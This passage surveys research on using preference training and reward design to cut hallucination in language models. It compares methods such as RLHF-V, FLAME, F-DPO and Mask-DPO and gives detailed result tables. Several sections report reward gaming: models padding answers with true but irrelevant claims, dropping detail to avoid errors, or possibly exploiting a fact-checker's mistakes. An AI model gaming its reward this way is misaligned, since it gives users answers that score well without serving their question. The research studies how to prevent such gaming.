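| Training | Parts with no relevance error | Sentences with no factual error | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.05 |
| RLHF on overall preferences | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.10 |
| Separate rewards, relevance weight 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
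| Separate rewards, relevance weight 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| Separate rewards, relevance weight 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

These scores favour the models trained on separate rewards, because the reward models that produced the scores were also used to train them. But human raters who checked 200 answers also found fewer errors of each type when the model was trained on separate rewards than when it was trained on overall preferences. On overall quality, they preferred the model trained on separate rewards for 61 questions and the other model for 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

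RLHF on overall preferences also reduced factual errors, which is direct evidence that ordinary human feedback can reduce hallucination. However, the conditions favoured this result, because raters had the relevant passages and Wu and colleagues told them to base their choices on the errors they found.

Changing the relevance weight changed all three scores. When relevance counted for more, answers became 24% shorter, less complete and less accurate. When it counted for less, they became 11% longer and drew more on the passages, so a larger share of their sentences was correct. The way the reward is calculated helps explain this. A true but irrelevant sentence with no commas receives 0.5 minus the relevance weight, leaving a reward of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 in the three versions. Padding an answer with true statements therefore always raises the reward, and raises it most when the relevance weight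 is low.

Wu and colleagues also removed one reward model at a time and measured the effect on a separate set of questions. Without the relevance reward, answers grew 76% longer as the model copied large amounts of text from the passages. Training on only the relevance and completeness rewards lowered the share of sentences free of factual errors from 73.5% to 64.0%, whereas the full method raised it to 82.5%. Wu and colleagues found that without the factuality reward, the model answered questions directly and stopped consulting the passages, which caused many hallucinations.

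Unlike ordinary RLHF, their method scores each property separately and shows where each error is. Another of their experiments suggests that showing where errors are helps by itself. They trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using an automatic toxicity score as the only reward. Scoring the whole text reduced average toxicity from 0.192 to 0.130, while scoring each sentence reduced it to 0.081. Some of the improvement in answering questions may therefore have come from locating errors rather than from scoring accuracy and relevance separately.

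### Correcting errors instead of scoring answers

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, had raters rewrite the faulty parts of answers about images. They collected about 1,400 answers, averaging 64 words and 2.65 corrections each. Each original answer and its corrected version form a preference pair with nearly the same length, tone and layout. DPO on these pairs therefore trains the model mainly on the difference between the error and the correction, so a rater's taste for long or confident answers has little effect on the result.

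The published headline figure, a 34.8% reduction in hallucination, covers only errors about objects, which fell from 33.6% of answers to 21.9% on a test of 146 images and questions. Answers with a hallucination of any type fell from 74.7% to 55.5%.

Half of the reduction in the overall rate came before preference learning, when Yu and colleagues gave the model extra supervised training on human answers to short questions about images. That training brought the rate down to 65.1%. It did not reduce errors about objects, so the corrections seem to account for all of the improvement there.

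Yu and colleagues also modified DPO so that the corrected words counted five times as much as the unchanged ones. Ordinary DPO on the same corrections gave a hallucination rate of 57.5%, only three more faulty answers out of 146 than the modified version. The content of the pairs evidently mattered much more than the new loss. They also trained the same model on 2,200 overall rankings collected for LLaVA-RLHF, a rival project. Training on only 200 corrected answers reduced hallucination by about as much, though the two datasets also contained different answers.

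GPT-4's scores for the model were mixed, although Yu and colleagues conclude that it became more trustworthy without losing helpfulness. Its scores rose from 89.3 to 93.1 for conversation and from 33.4 to 40.0 for informativeness, but fell from 79.7 to 75.3 for detailed description and from 97.7 to 91.6 for complex reasoning. Nobody rated interestingness, but Yu and colleagues describe LLaVA-RLHF's short answers as usually far more engaging than their own model's, with long additions that were sometimes unreasonable or irrelevant. LLaVA-RLHF hallucinated in 72.6% of its answers. The two systems started from different models, so the comparison only weakly suggests that the corrections removed some liveliness along with the errors.

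### Separate scores for rules and safety

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained with one reward model for overall preference and another for rules. The 23 rules included bans on giving financial advice and claiming to have feelings. In one task, raters chose the best of several replies. In another, they tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule. Training on preferences alone made the replies more popular but increased rule violations. Adding the rule scores and more hostile questions to the training reduced violations, and raters still preferred the resulting model to the original.

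The rules left most questions of fact to a separate mechanism, in which Sparrow could search the web and show an extract beside its reply. Raters judged whether the extract supported the reply. When the best version showed evidence, its reply was plausible and supported 78% of the time. Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that a supported reply can still be false.

Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, trained mainly on more than 1.4 million comparisons that Meta had collected. Each model was more accurate on comparisons for its own property. On helpfulness pairs where raters considered one answer significantly better, the helpfulness model picked that answer 80.7% of the time and the safety model 64.6%. On the equivalent safety pairs, the safety model was right 94.3% of the time and the helpfulness model 89.9%.

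Meta kept accuracy as part of helpfulness rather than scoring it separately. But it built both reward models from versions of the chat model so that they would have the same knowledge. A reward model with less knowledge than the chat model might have favoured hallucinations.

### How the scores are combined

Separate scores still have to be combined into one decision, and the formula determines how much a fault in one property matters. LaMDA discards a reply that fails the safety threshold, however interesting it is. Llama 2 uses the score from its safety reward model if the prompt looks risky or that score is below 0.15, and otherwise uses the score from its helpfulness reward model. Helpfulness therefore can't outweigh a danger that the safety model has detected. However, the threshold catches only 55% of unsafe answers on Meta's own test, and the rest can still earn a high score for helpfulness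 unless the prompt looks risky.

Sparrow lets high scores make up for low ones more easily. When it chooses among finished replies, it multiplies a preference score by the geometric mean of the rule scores, which are the predicted probabilities that the reply keeps each rule. Suppose a reply has a 10% chance of keeping one of the 23 rules and is certain to keep the other 22. The geometric mean is 0.1^(1/23), or about 0.90, so an almost certain violation lowers the reply's score by only about a tenth. The reply could still be chosen if its preference score were a little higher than the others'. Treating accuracy as one rule among many would create the same problem.

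### What separate labels add and what they cost

Specific questions make raters more consistent. Glaese and colleagues had people judge the same conversations against specific rules and against one general rule about harm. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.53 for the specific rules and 0.37 for the general one. Answers to specific questions are also easier for a model to learn from. Wu and colleagues' completeness model ordered 70.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 57.2% for their model of overall preference.

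Rating each property separately can take raters little extra time. In Wu and colleagues' study, raters took about six minutes to mark the errors in one answer, and about as long to compare four answers to the same question. They earned about $1.65 for either task. Writing a new answer took about 15 minutes. However, scoring every sentence during training needs more computation, and each new task needs its own list of errors. Looking up claims, as LaMDA's raters did for groundedness, also takes more time.

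Separate labels aren't necessarily independent. Wu and colleagues' raters didn't check text for factual errors if they had already marked it as irrelevant, so a falsehood in a digression got no factuality label. A single label may also combine two properties. HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the same series as HelpSteer3, has human scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) reuses those scores to test a model acting as a judge, and defines correctness as including all pertinent facts without errors. Under that definition, an accurate answer that omits facts could get the same score as a complete answer that contains a mistake.

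With separate scores, the developer sets the weights openly instead of leaving them to raters. Google chose LaMDA's weights of 3, 1 and 1 because they worked well across its measures. It could change them without retraining the model, since they apply only when LaMDA picks a reply. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, had to train a new model for each set of weights. Kempt and colleagues object that LaMDA's only source of norms was Google's own list of safety objectives, and they treat its other measures as technical. But giving sensibleness three times the weight of interestingness is also a value judgement, about how dull a reply users should accept in return for fewer mistakes. Kempt and colleagues also warn that safety measures could make a chatbot so inoffensive that it becomes unappealing, but on average LaMDA's replies became both safer and more interesting.

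Researchers still collect separate human ratings for each property, especially for models that work with images. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a survey of such models, describes reducing hallucination as a central goal of their preference data. For *MM-RLHF* (2025), raters scored each answer on faithfulness to the image, helpfulness and ethics, gave their reasons, and then ranked all the answers. In the final ranking, the raters decide how much each property counts, but the separate scores can still be used to check their ranking.

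In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), five people rated 5,660 answers on four scales, including factual correctness. The purpose was to check that both answers in each pair were good in general, so that the benchmark would test whether a reward model could identify which one suited a particular user. This check is useful in any study of taste because it makes an answer less likely to win simply by being more accurate. None of these newer sets of ratings has a separate score for interestingness. Later experiments on factual accuracy mostly replace human labels with automatic checks, while researchers training models for creative writing have developed their own measures of what readers enjoy.

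## Experiments with preference pairs chosen for factual accuracy

Researchers can test whether preference optimisation can make a model more accurate by keeping DPO and changing how they choose the preferred answer. In most of these experiments, an automatic fact-checker chooses it instead of a human rater. The results therefore support preference optimisation as a method, but they do not show that human feedback reduces hallucination. A fact-checker can look up every claim, which raters seldom have time to do, and it does not reward lively writing.

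### Ranking answers by the accuracy of their claims

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues trained models to write short biographies and answer medical questions. They collected ten model-written biographies of each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. GPT-3.5 split every answer into claims, and a smaller model checked them against Wikipedia, as in FActScore. When two answers to the same prompt had different shares of supported claims, the one with the higher share was preferred, so ten biographies of one person can give up to 45 pairs.

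Another version of the method used no outside source. GPT-3.5 turned each claim in a response into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a language model answered it 20 times. If the most common answer came up 15 times, the claim scored 0.75. The response with the higher average score across its claims became the preferred one. This works only if a model's answers are more consistent when they are correct than when they are incorrect.

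The table gives the average number of claims per answer for models built on Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Biographies: correct / wrong | Share correct | Medical answers: correct / wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| SFT alone | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| DPO, pairs ranked using Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
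| DPO, pairs ranked by model confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |

In the published headline results, DPO reduced the share of wrong claims by 58% and 40% compared with Llama-2-Chat, Meta's general chatbot. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the preference pairs from the effect of specialising in one task. But DPO achieved at least as large a reduction compared with the SFT model, which had the same specialised training.

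The gains were smaller than the headline figures when Tian and colleagues applied the Wikipedia version to Llama-2-Chat, which had already been through RLHF. The share of wrong claims still fell from 25.2% to 16.9% in biographies and from 36.4% to 31.8% in medical answers, with little change in the number of correct claims.

The people in the test were not in the training data, so the models can't simply have memorised the right biographies. They must have become better at using what they already knew, or at leaving out doubtful claims. The confidence version's labels contain no outside facts, yet in biographies it removed 60% of the wrong claims and only 7% of the correct ones. This supports Schulman's assumption that a model has some usable indication of what it knows, though the indication isn't always strong. With the older Llama-1, the same method raised the accuracy of medical answers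 only from 63.0% to 64.2%.

Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to rank the pairs and to measure the result, so the models could have learned to exploit its mistakes. To check, they paid people to compare Llama-1's answers with Wikipedia. These reviewers found that accuracy rose from 58.2% to 84.6% for biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% for medical answers, so most of the improvement was real.

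The writing became plainer after training on these pairs. GPT-4 judged the new answers less conversational than those of the SFT model in 77.5% of 40 comparisons for Llama-1 and 65.6% of 32 for Llama-2. Some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order. Readers were not asked whether the answers were duller, but a score that counts only correct claims does not reward good storytelling.

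### Why more accurate examples can increase hallucination

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot study in which Llama-2 7B wrote less factually accurate biographies after training on pairs whose preferred answers came from a model that could consult documents. The documents were meant to improve the pairs.

| Model | FActScore | Correct / wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.1 | 14.4 / 22.0 |
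| Base model with retrieved documents | 55.4 | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| SFT on the base model's own answers | 37.9 | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| SFT on answers written with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO, own answers ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO, answers written with documents preferred to own answers | 23.5 | 12.7 / 34.9 |

The answers written using documents were much more accurate than the base model's, but training the model to prefer them lowered its FActScore from 39.1 to 23.5. Training it instead on pairs made only from its own answers raised the score to 41.6.

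Lin and colleagues think the retrieved documents introduced facts that the model hadn't learned. By Schulman's reasoning about imitation, a model that learns to give the exact date of an election in one politician's biography may then invent such dates for others.

*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem with Llama-3.1-8B. When only the preferred answers were written with a reference document, the share of correct sentences fell from 49.2% to 39.4%. The model also wrote more than twice as much, with correct sentences across the test questions rising from 461 to 877 and wrong ones from 476 to 1,347. In both studies, the preferred and rejected answers came from different prompts, so the model could have learned to imitate the length and detail of well-documented answers, whether or not the facts in them were new to it.

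Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts more directly in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, short factual questions many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts.

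The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point of highest accuracy on separate questions, the unknown facts had done almost no harm. If training continued until the model had learned everything, they did a great deal. A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K is the share of training examples that were known facts the model had learned to answer, and U is the share that were unknown facts it had learned to answer. Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy about as much as learning to answer with a known one raised it. In the worst case, when the training data contained only unknown facts, accuracy on questions the model had originally known well fell from 95.6% after a short period of training to 55.8% at the end.

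Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented most of this damage. With a dataset in which half the questions were unknown, the model originally answered every question and got 43.0% right. After the replacement, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%, while right answers fell from 43% to 36%.

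In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the loss of accuracy in newer models and concluded that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things. For example, learning that an invented place called Bergadena is in Greece makes the model more likely to put Milan there too. They taught a model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names like this one and others with random codes. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 percentage points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 with the codes. Schulman had predicted that unfamiliar facts would teach a habit of guessing, but a general habit should have reduced accuracy by similar amounts in both cases, since the model had learned all the invented facts in each.

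The codes may look so unlike real names that the model treats questions about them as a separate kind, so a guessing habit might not carry over. Both studies also count errors on questions the model could answer before, whereas Schulman was concerned with invented answers to questions it could never answer. The errors in the FLAME pilot look more like invention than forgetting, because training on answers written with documents added 12.9 wrong claims per biography but removed only 1.7 correct ones.

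A fairly simple way to reduce interference is to penalize the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself, much like the KL penalty in RLHF. When Kaplan and colleagues did this, the loss of known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2. On an ordinary instruction-following dataset, training with the penalty gave a slightly higher AlpacaEval score than normal SFT (52.3% against 50.5%), and the model answered more of the factual questions correctly (85.2% against 79.5%). These experiments all used SFT, so they don't establish how far the same mechanism operates in DPO.

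It seems safest to build preference pairs from the model's own answers. Gu and colleagues compared pairs written by the model being trained with pairs written entirely by another model, InternLM2. Llama-3.1-8B got 77.5% of its sentences correct after training on its own answers, but only 59.4% after training on InternLM2's.

### Training for accuracy and instruction following together

Biographies are a convenient test of factual accuracy because almost everything in them should be true. But a general chatbot also has to write stories, and fact-checking is a poor way to judge them. Lin and colleagues designed the full FLAME method for this mix of factual and creative requests and applied it to Llama-2 70B.

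The method first uses a language model to classify whether each prompt needs a factual answer. For prompts that do, SFT uses answers that the base model generated when given a few examples. For the rest, it uses answers written by people. The model therefore learns style and creativity from people, while its factual answers stay close to the information it learned in pretraining.

The next step builds two sets of preference pairs from the fine-tuned model's answers. For the instruction-following pairs, the model itself scores each answer from 1 to 5. For the factuality pairs, which cover only the factual prompts, a separate checker looks up each claim and calculates the share that is correct. The answer with the highest share becomes the preferred one, and the answer with the lowest becomes the rejected one. The method discards the pair if their instruction-following scores differ by more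 than 0.5, because some pairs would otherwise reward an accurate answer that ignored the question. DPO then trains the model on both sets.

The win rate in the next table is against a model trained with standard SFT and then with DPO on instruction-following pairs only. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses on AlpacaEval.

| SFT | Pairs used in DPO | Win rate | FActScore on biographies | Correct / wrong claims |
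|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 27.1% | 44.7 | 21.1 / 26.8 |
| Standard | Instruction following | 50.0% | 42.3 | 24.6 / 35.0 |
| Standard | Factuality | 40.8% | 47.1 | 19.8 / 23.9 |
| Standard | Both | 51.7% | 44.9 | 23.7 / 30.3 |
| FLAME | None | 29.1% | 49.5 | 19.9 / 19.5 |
| FLAME | Instruction following | 50.4% | 46.3 | 24.0 / 28.7 |
| FLAME | Both | 51.2% | 47.9 | 25.9 / 28.5 |

Each set of pairs had a drawback when used alone. Instruction-following pairs made the model much more popular, but its answers on AlpacaEval became 64% longer and its biographies less accurate. Factuality pairs made the biographies more accurate, but the model lost to the standard version about 59% of the time. With the complete method, FActScore was 5.6 points higher than after standard training, and the win rate was 51.2%, too close to 50% to count as a gain or a loss. The biographies also contained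 slightly more correct claims, so the improvement in accuracy didn't come from writing less.

Most of that 5.6-point gain came from changing the SFT, which alone raised the score from 42.3 to 46.3. Adding the factuality pairs raised it by another 1.6 points. The pairs mattered more on two broader sets of factual prompts, where they added 4.8 and 3.9 points after SFT had added 2.3 and 2.1. Even after the full training, more than half the claims in the biographies were wrong.

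When Lin and colleagues started from standard SFT, building factuality pairs for every prompt instead of only factual prompts raised FActScore by 1.8 points but lowered the win rate from 51.7% to 46.8%. Rewarding accuracy where it doesn't matter seems to make a model less useful elsewhere.

Combining the two scores caused less of a problem than theory might suggest. In one variant, Lin and colleagues chose the factuality pairs by a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on instruction following and 5 on factuality. This gave a FActScore of 45.1 and a win rate of 50.1%, about the same as with separate scores. What the labels measured seems to have mattered more than whether they came from one score or two.

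Llama-2-Chat 70B, which Meta trained largely on human judgements, won 66.2% of the time against the standard model but had a FActScore of only 33.2 on biographies. It wrote about as many correct claims as the standard model and 8.6 more wrong ones. Meta used different data at every stage, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback.

### Correcting labels in an existing dataset

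Fact-checkers can also correct existing preference data. Chaduvula and colleagues developed F-DPO for pairs like the one about Australia's capital, where a rater may prefer the confident wrong answer. Each answer gets a label h, which is 0 if it is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. If the preferred answer contains a hallucination and the rejected one doesn't, F-DPO swaps them. It keeps the original preference when both answers are factual or both contain hallucinations, so those preferences can still reflect style.

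F-DPO also trains harder on pairs that differ in accuracy. Ordinary DPO minimises −log σ(β · m), where m is the change in the log-probability of the preferred answer, A, minus the change for the rejected answer, B. F-DPO minimises

−log σ(β · (m − λ · Δh))

where Δh is 1 if only A is factual and 0 otherwise. The main experiments set λ at 100. Suppose β is 0.1 and m has reached 50. Ordinary DPO would by then be pushing at under 1% of its maximum strength, since σ(−5) is about 0.007. F-DPO would still be pushing at over 99%, since σ(5) is about 0.993.

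Huang and colleagues did nearly the opposite, capping the gap between the two answers. With human preferences from HH-RLHF, the cap reduced confident errors from 1,718 to 1,627, or about 5%. The two approaches are compatible in principle, since a larger gap makes sense when a label is about accuracy and likely to be right, and a cap makes sense when the label might reflect only a rater's taste. But Chaduvula and colleagues measured how often their models were wrong, not how confident they were, so the larger gap may still have made the models more confident in their errors.

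The training data combined pairs from Skywork, a public dataset of preferences from people and models, with answers into which a language model had inserted two or three plausible errors. There were 45,000 pairs in all. The following hallucination rates are for answers to held-out prompts.

| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
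| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO increased hallucination in five of the seven models and reduced it in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B. F-DPO did better than standard DPO in all seven, but it left Gemma-2-2B worse than before any training.

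To separate the effects of the method's two parts, Chaduvula and colleagues swapped the responses in mislabelled pairs and then trained with ordinary DPO. This reduced hallucination in all five models, from 8.0% to 3.6% in Qwen2.5-14B but only from 30.2% to 28.0% in Qwen3-8B. In most models, more of the full method's improvement came from its extra emphasis on the factual pairs, but for Gemma-2-9B, swapping alone worked slightly better than the full method.

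These figures need some caution because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results. If it classed a false claim as true, it would reward the claim in training and miss the error in the test. Its labelling instructions were much stricter than its scoring instructions and counted vague, incomplete or unverifiable answers as hallucinations, so the "factual" label partly reflected clarity and completeness. The judge also treated compliance with harmful requests as a factual failing. It gave 1 out of 10 for factuality to an answer that agreed to help break into an agency's encrypted communications, and 9 to one that declined. Some of the apparent fall in hallucination may therefore be an increase in refusals.

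Two checks are more reassuring. GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed fairly well with human judgements on a sample of answers, with a correlation of 0.8. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, which doesn't need a judge, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 50.0% to 58.5%, while standard DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

F-DPO also raised helpfulness scores in all seven models on the held-out prompts. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 4.8 out of 10 before training to 7.1, compared with 5.9 after standard DPO. On AlpacaEval, whose prompts come from a different source, most differences in helpfulness were tiny. Qwen3-8B, which had the most impressive result on the held-out prompts, had the worst change on AlpacaEval, where its helpfulness fell from 8.2 to 8.0 and its hallucination rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend the method for factual and safety-critical tasks, not for creative ones.

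### Learning from the correct parts of an answer

Swapping labels still treats a whole answer as right or wrong. Suppose the preferred answer has four correct sentences and one false one, while the rejected answer has one correct and four false. Ordinary DPO makes the false sentence in the preferred answer more likely and the correct sentence in the rejected answer less likely.

Gu and colleagues' method, Mask-DPO, promotes only the correct sentences in the preferred answer and discourages only the false ones in the rejected answer. It leaves the other sentences out of the loss, which is possible because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences, each given the text before it.

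The Mask-DPO paper trained Llama-3.1-8B on its own answers to about 8,000 questions, using a model called ANAH-v2 to label each sentence as correct or incorrect. On questions about new topics, the share of correct sentences rose from 49.2% to 68.4% with ordinary DPO and to 77.5% with Mask-DPO, which skips misleading sentences during training. ANAH-v2 produced both these scores and the training labels, so FActScore is a better guide. It rose from 19.4 to 23.4 with ordinary DPO and to 25.6 with Mask-DPO. Mask-DPO did better on both measures, but by FActScore most of the gain came from ordinary DPO on well-chosen pairs.

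The biographies show what the model gave up. Mask-DPO had not trained on biographies, yet it raised FActScore on them from 30.3 to 39.4.

| Llama-3.1-8B | FActScore on biographies | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.3 | 16.8 | 31.6 |
| Method of Tian and colleagues | 38.0 | 15.9 | 24.0 |
| Mask-DPO | 39.4 | 12.2 | 15.2 |

Mask-DPO halved the number of wrong claims but also removed more than a quarter of the correct ones. The earlier method kept almost all the correct claims but made 8.7 more errors per biography. The two methods have nearly the same factual precision, so their FActScores are similar, even though a reader who wanted a full account would prefer the earlier method and one who needed to avoid mistakes would prefer Mask-DPO.

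Training on more topics also improved accuracy. With a third of the data, one question on each of 2,682 topics gave 69.0% correct sentences on the original test, while three questions on each of 894 topics gave 65.0%. None of the test topics appeared in training, so the model seems to learn something general about which claims to make, and to learn it better from a wider range of topics.

### Combining imperfect fact-checkers

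All these methods inherit their fact-checkers' mistakes. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, tried to reduce this problem by keeping only the pairs on which two checkers agreed. One measures how closely a summary's sentences resemble the source's, and the other estimates whether the source implies the summary. The checkers disagreed on 27% to 37% of pairs. The two summaries in each pair had very similar wording, so the model had little difference in style to learn from.

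Four models were trained to summarise news articles and Reddit posts in one sentence. Factual consistency, measured with a third checker called AlignScore, rose in every case. The gain for news was 24.7 points for BART, a small model from before the chatbot era, but only 2.6 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.7 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Choosing preference pairs with only one of the other two checkers sometimes made the newer models worse than before training, while using both and discarding cases where the two disagreed always improved on the starting model. Keeping those cases worked better for GPT-J on Reddit posts, where the best score was 95.6 without the filter and 93.8 with it.

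For comparison, Ye and colleagues tested RLHF with people's overall preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. It lowered AlignScore in all three models, from 84.9 to 73.1 in BART, from 89.6 to 81.5 in GPT-J and from 91.4 to 90.2 in Llama. That fits the evidence that raters overlook errors, although the RLHF models also differed in their training algorithm and in the summaries they learned from.

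GPT-4o-mini compared the more consistent summaries with those from the starting models for overall quality, and preferred the starting model's in seven of eight comparisons. Against the RLHF models' summaries, the more consistent ones won only 39% to 43% of the time. In its explanations, GPT-4o-mini mostly mentioned missing detail. The training had taught the models to leave out things they might get wrong. This made their summaries less likely to contain errors, but also less informative. The preference pairs did not reward detail, so the training did not discourage these omissions.

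## Experiments that compare rewards for accuracy, detail and relevance

Online reinforcement learning makes it easier for a model to raise its score by leaving things out, because the model keeps writing new answers during training and can discover easy ways to increase the reward. An answer with a single correct fact has a factual precision of 100%, the same as an answer with 50 facts that are all correct, and it is much easier to write. Adding a reward for detail stops the model from raising its score this way, but the model can then add true statements that have little to do with the question.

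In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) describe an early experiment at Meta in which they asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could provide more information on immigration law, about which it then listed many correct facts. The answer did well on precision and detail but told the reader almost nothing about Wildes.

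### A reward with three parts

To discourage such answers, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added a check on relevance. They score each answer by

F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · [preferred to the reference answer]

T is the number of checkable claims in the answer, and F is the number that VeriScore labels as supported. The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second term rewards detail, and its logarithm makes each extra fact worth less than the one before. The bracket equals 1 if a language model acting as a judge rates the answer above one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The judge assesses general quality as well as relevance.

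Suppose λ is 0.1, and a relevant answer has 18 correct claims out of 20. Its first two terms are 18/21 + 0.1 · log(19), or about 1.15. An irrelevant answer with 30 correct claims out of 30 gets 30/31 + 0.1 · log(31), or about 1.31. If only the relevant answer gets the bonus, μ must be above about 0.16 for it to score higher. Without the reward for detail, μ would need to be above about 0.11.

The researchers first used SFT to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering, then trained it with GRPO. The table gives averages over six sets of factual questions. The win rates show how often GPT-4o preferred a trained model's answer to the starting model's.

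| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Correct claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
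| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The main published results come from the model trained on precision and relevance, but not detail. Its hallucination rate was 23.1 percentage points lower than the starting model's, it made 23% more correct claims, and on average it was no less helpful. Rewarding precision and detail without relevance gave the best scores for factual accuracy but the worst win rate, because the model added general facts that were true but irrelevant. The other reward terms also outweighed relevance when λ and μ were both 0.1, as the worked example suggests.

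Rewarding precision alone did not make the answers less detailed in this experiment, although the researchers warn that it can. The total number of claims fell from 45.6 to 40.1, but the number of correct claims rose. The 1 in the denominator probably helped, because it means this version of precision rewards some detail. One correct claim out of one scores only 0.5, while 18 out of 20 scores 0.86.

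DPO on pairs chosen for precision reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but won only 37.8% of comparisons. Those pairs were not chosen for relevance, so a fairer test of online training is to compare DPO with GRPO on precision alone, which won 43.5%. Much of the advantage over DPO therefore came from the relevance term. The initial SFT contributed nearly half of the gain in precision, raising it to 55.9% while reducing the number of correct claims to 17.5.

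Win rates on individual benchmarks varied around the average. The model won 65.2% of comparisons on LongFact, a set of questions that call for several paragraphs, but only 47.1% on the hard questions from the Factory benchmark. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues say they did not have people check the answers because of the cost.

### An attempt to reproduce the gains

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained the same Llama model with Meta's reward. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on a broader set of factual prompts, about a tenth of the published gains, and the number of correct claims fell. But they ran only 11% of the original training steps and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, so the result is weak evidence of what the full training would achieve.

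In their analysis of the reward, 36% of the biographies the model wrote after training contained true but irrelevant claims, and answers with more of these claims tended to earn a higher reward. The relevance bonus was too small to offset this. About two-fifths of the long answers from the other methods they tested also contained such claims, so the reward may have mainly failed to prevent the padding rather than caused it.

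VeriScore, the usual test of such models, also counts irrelevant claims. When Amatya and colleagues excluded them, precision fell by between 4 and 15 points for every method that produced long answers. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of search results lowered precision by about 20 points. Each of these changes to the test affected the scores more than any of the training methods did.

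They also retrained FLAME, the DPO method that uses fact-checking only for prompts that need it. The retrained model again wrote more accurate biographies than the standard model, but it won only 37.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, compared with the published 51.2%. They had to replace the original reward models and judge, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the result makes the claim that FLAME improves accuracy without reducing helpfulness seem less certain.

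### Rewarding only answers with no contradiction

Meta's reward gives partial credit, so a model can raise its score slightly by adding one more safe fact. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reward without partial credit, Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward). A language model compares the whole answer with passages from web pages. The answer scores 1 if nothing in it contradicts the passages and 0 otherwise.

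They trained Qwen3-8B on questions from real chatbot conversations and compared several rewards. In the table, long-form hallucination is the share of incorrect claims, and short-form hallucination is the share of short questions answered wrongly when the model is allowed to say "I don't know".

| Training | Long-form hallucination | Short-form hallucination | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
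| DPO on factual pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| RL, overall quality rated by a language model | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| RL, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
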